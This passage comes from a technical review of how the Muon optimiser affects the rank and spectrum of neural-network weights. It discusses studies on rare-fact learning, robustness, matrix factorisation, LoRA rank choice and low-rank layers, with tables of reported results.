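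Updates with equal singular values can still make the singular values of the weights less even. For example, subtracting 0.5 from the singular values 3, 1 and 1 lowers the effective rank to 2.22. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) use the same starting values as a counterexample in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*. They prove that, in an idealised regression model, the singular values can become either more even or less even, depending on the data. Updates can also partly cancel each other. The 2×2 identity matrix and the matrix that swaps two coordinates are both possible Muon updates, but their sum has rank one.

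### Learning rare associations

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, argue that making updates even helps language models learn facts that are rare in the training text. They treat some weight matrices as memories, each a sum of rank-one matrices, one per fact. For example, such a matrix turns a vector for "the United Nations headquarters is located in" into a vector for "New York City".

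If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, each fact has its own singular direction. A fact that appears 100 times as often as another then contributes about 100 times as much to the gradient at first, as in the 2 by 2 example. Muon removes this difference. Wang and colleagues proved that a one-layer model trained with Muon on classes of unequal frequency learns them at balanced rates whatever vectors represent the classes, while with Adam the balance depends on those vectors.

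They then trained a language model with 160 million weights for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. In each attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier words the model uses, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. Feed-forward layers then process the result.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the full improvement |
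|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these | 3.565 | 100% |

Muon helps the value and output matrices more than the query and key matrices. Both pairs have the same number of weights, so size doesn't explain the difference. Earlier research had identified the value, output and feed-forward matrices as the places where language models store facts. On a separate task with common and rare classes, both optimisers did well on the common classes, but Muon did better on the rare ones. Muon also produced weight matrices with more even singular values.

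This is the clearest case so far in which high rank has a purpose. A matrix that stores 1,000 facts with perpendicular vectors needs a rank of 1,000. But in this account, the model needs high rank to store what it has learned, and the even updates help it learn. The experiments don't show that raising the rank of the weights another way would have the same benefit.

### Robustness and transfer

Ruan and colleagues tested whether Muon's advantage extends beyond the original task. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and a ViT-S vision transformer with 22 million. They also trained language models with 124 million and 354 million weights, and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser.

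They then tested the image classifiers on images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, and the language models on text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result for all four models, though plain SGD did slightly better on blur and digital distortions with ResNet-18. To test transfer, they froze the image networks and trained a new linear classifier on their features for each of four other datasets. Muon matched or beat the other optimisers every time. The language models trained with Muon also did better after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, even though all the models were fine-tuned with Adam.

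Ruan and colleagues measured the effective rank of the hidden states (the layers' outputs), not of the weights. Their formula uses squared singular values. The table gives the effective rank averaged over 12 layers, and the final-layer margin of ViT-S (its score advantage for the correct class) on corrupted images.

| Optimiser | Effective rank, 124-million-weight language model | Effective rank, ViT-S | Final margin, ViT-S |
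|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | not tested | 3.39 | 2.74 |
| Adam | 11.12 | 1.86 | 3.13 |
| Muon | 16.00 | 6.88 | 3.29 |

Muon is highest in every column, but the order of SGD and Adam varies. On ViT-S, SGD gave a higher effective rank than Adam but a smaller margin, and did worse on corrupted images. Effective rank therefore doesn't reliably predict robustness across optimisers.

Ruan and colleagues also proved that Muon gives larger margins and a higher effective rank than Adam at equal loss, in a simplified model where classes belong to groups, such as breeds of dog. With 100 classes per group and equally strong group and class features, Adam separates the groups 101 times as strongly as the classes within them, compared with about 10 times for Muon. The model has only one input per class, so its training and test data are the same and there is no generalisation gap.

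Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, measured the rank of the weights. They trained three networks to classify three-dimensional shapes, with four runs per setting and separately tuned learning rates and weight decay. The Muon optimizer raised the networks' test accuracy from 76.9% to 82.1%, from 84.5% to 87.2% and from 87.1% to 89.1%. The weight matrices trained with Muon had a higher stable rank and effective rank in most layers of each network.

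This is some of the best evidence that high-rank weights go with good predictions, but Stupariu and Manolache do not claim that the rank caused the improvement. A different network, trained on two molecular datasets, did about equally well with Muon and Adam on one and worse with Muon on the other. The shape classifiers trained with Muon also had a much sharper loss, with a largest curvature 5 to 22 times that of the Adam networks. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of generalisation measures favoured networks whose weights can move far before the training error rises, so it would probably have ranked the Adam classifiers above the Muon ones.

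### When rank and performance separate

Beneventano and colleagues found that AdamW lowered the stable rank of the weights in small language models, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower validation loss. But AdamW did better in a small vision transformer of matched design and training budget, trained on CIFAR-10. Neither optimiser lowered the rank there, so Muon had less rank loss to prevent. AdamW's advantage probably doesn't extend to vision transformers in general, since Muon did well on the larger ViT-S.

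In a separate run on a language model with 124 million weights, the matrices that feed the attention layers had an effective rank of 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW. Effective rank here is the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. The reported nuclear norms, 655.7 and 386.0, imply Frobenius norms of about 86 and 82, so the difference in rank is not simply a difference in the size of the weights. But a random square matrix of width 768 would have an effective rank of about 550. The rank with Muon is therefore high only compared with AdamW, and these weights are far from the nearly orthogonal ones that make the Koopman-based bound small.

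Beneventano and colleagues ran this comparison once. An AI system produced the whole paper except a section on how the paper was made, though the researchers checked the theorems and experimental logs. The paper still has a placeholder in place of a plot meant to support one of the theory's main assumptions.

Goyal and Ramkumar changed the updates more selectively. Their method picks a threshold and sets only the singular values above it, or only those below it, to 1. They trained a 12-layer language model on 0.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Before each adjustment, all the singular values were far below 1, so the method always strengthened the chosen directions.

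| Training method | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Muon | 3.280 |
| Only values below 0.003 raised to 1 | 3.309 |
| AdamW, with a gradually rising learning rate at the start | 3.396 |
| Only values below 0.001 raised to 1 | 3.409 |
| Only values above 0.0001 raised to 1 | 3.425 |
| Only values above 0.003 raised to 1 | 3.875 |

Raising all but the few largest singular values worked nearly as well as Muon, although the values raised accounted for at most 13% of the squared Frobenius norm. The directions with small singular values therefore contain useful information, and Muon helps by making updates along them large enough to affect training.

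The rank of the final weights only partly tracks the loss. Variants that raised only the largest singular values had the lowest effective rank and did badly, but variants that raised the smallest ones kept about the same rank as Muon without matching its loss. With a threshold of 0.001, one such variant did slightly worse than AdamW, whose weights had lost much of their rank. Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that an even spectrum is easy to maintain but "isn't what drives performance".

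Their experiment with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. As they raised the threshold above which Muon acts, accuracy fell gradually from Muon's level towards SGD's. But even at high thresholds, the final weights were much better conditioned than those trained with SGD. Goyal and Ramkumar also cite research by Shumaylov and colleagues in which updates with randomly chosen singular values did almost as well as Muon.

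### Faster fitting and a smaller gap

Validation loss is the training loss plus the generalisation gap, so an optimiser can lower it by reducing either. In Goyal and Ramkumar's language-model experiment, the validation loss stayed almost equal to the training loss. Muon's 0.116 advantage over AdamW in validation loss therefore came almost entirely from fitting the training text better in the same number of steps.

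This is normal for language models, which see most of their training text about once. Each new batch is text the model has not yet learned from, so the training loss is already close to the loss on new data. These models are also far from fitting their training text exactly, unlike the over-parameterised image classifiers of the original puzzle. When the gap between training and test loss is close to zero, a theory of why it is small cannot explain why one optimiser does better than another. Wang and colleagues' comparison after 10,000 steps is also mainly evidence about how fast the models learn.

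The image experiments are more relevant to the puzzle, because those networks are trained on each example many times. ViT-S, for example, was trained for 300 passes through ImageNet. But test accuracy alone doesn't show whether Muon narrows the gap between training and test accuracy or only fits the training data better. If Muon raised training accuracy from 90% to 95% and test accuracy from 77% to 82%, the gap would still be 13 points. Researchers would need to compare the optimisers at equal training loss to find out whether Muon makes the gap smaller.

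Muon doesn't always fit the training data better, either. In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) compared optimisers on factorising 100 by 100 matrices. They tuned the learning rate for each optimiser, because the final loss typically varied by about 11 orders of magnitude between learning rates on the factorisation and completion problems.

| Problem | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
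|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-15 matrix, condition number 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Rank-15 matrix, condition number 625 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 |
| Matrix completion, condition number 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Non-negative factors of rank 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0061 | 0.48 |

AdamW or gradient descent performed best on plain factorisation, and Muon and AdamW were about equal on matrix completion. Muon usually did much better than the others when the factors could not contain negative numbers. Parviz and colleagues suggest that Muon's even updates discourage the factors from duplicating each other. The advantage disappeared when they factorised a smoother non-negative matrix, so it does not hold for all non-negative factorisation.

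### Limiting the rank of fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a trained weight matrix W and learns a change BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, studies how the choice of r affects the error on new data. Suppose the best possible change has rank r*. If r is smaller than r*, the model cannot represent the whole change. If r is at least r*, minimising the training loss without further regularisation gives an excess error of at most about

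constant × r · d / n,

up to a logarithm, where d is the width and n the number of examples. The spare directions have nothing useful to learn, so they fit noise. Raising r from 8 to 64 when r* is 8 makes this limit eight times larger. A penalty on the nuclear norm can remove the extra cost by shrinking the spare directions. The paper also claims that no method can do better than r · d / n, but for r well above r* this contradicts its own result for the nuclear-norm penalty.

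Arunan J tested the theory on simulated data with r* = 4, then fine-tuned two language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on 500 sentences labelled as positive or negative. The table gives the excess error in the simulation and the language models' validation loss.

| Rank allowed | Simulation, no penalty | Simulation, with penalty | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.430 | 0.403 | 0.440 |
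| 4 | 0.334 | 0.265 | 0.389 | 0.312 |
| 8 | 0.717 | 0.265 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| 32 | 1.831 | 0.265 | 0.400 | 0.271 |
| 128 | not tested | not tested | 0.519 | 0.642 |

The simulation fits the theory well, but the language models fit it less well. RoBERTa's LoRA matrices have about 37,000 weights at rank 1 and 1.2 million at rank 32. They were trained on only 500 examples, yet the loss was lowest at rank 32. The theory's r · d / n is already about 1.5 at rank 1, so the theory provides little information about training sets this small.

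At rank 128, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.8%. This may be a training failure rather than overfitting. All ranks used the same learning rate, and a higher rank adds more terms to BA, so each step can change the weights more. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, rank 128 caused no statistically significant harm.

Even where the theory holds, it concerns the rank of the change, BA. The resulting matrix W + BA normally has full rank whatever r is. The result is therefore evidence that learning in unnecessary directions can be harmful, but it doesn't show that high-rank weights are harmful.

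### Fixing low rank before training

A network can memorise data even when its weight matrices themselves have rank one. Zhang and colleagues' network does this with the ReLU, and *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal Plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that many other activation functions also work. But such a network responds to its input along only one direction.

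Forcing the weights to have low rank can prevent a network from representing the right function while still allowing it to memorise the training set. For example, if the first layer uses only the first of two input coordinates, the network gives the same output for (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). If the correct output is the second coordinate, the network must be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of these inputs. It can still fit a training set perfectly if no two examples share a first coordinate.

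Chen and colleagues restore the missing directions by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to each low-rank matrix, which takes one extra parameter per layer. A chain of such layers can reproduce any invertible matrix, but for a matrix of width 512 and low-rank parts of rank 8, their general construction needs 64 layers and about 524,000 parameters, twice as many as the original matrix.

These results concern what a network can represent, not what training will find, but they suggest a practical reason to start with full-rank layers even when the best solution is simple. A network with full-rank layers can respond to every direction while it learns which ones matter, whereas a strict limit on rank leaves it only a few directions at any stage of training. The part the full-rank network learns may still have low rank, as it mostly did in Thamm and colleagues' image classifiers.
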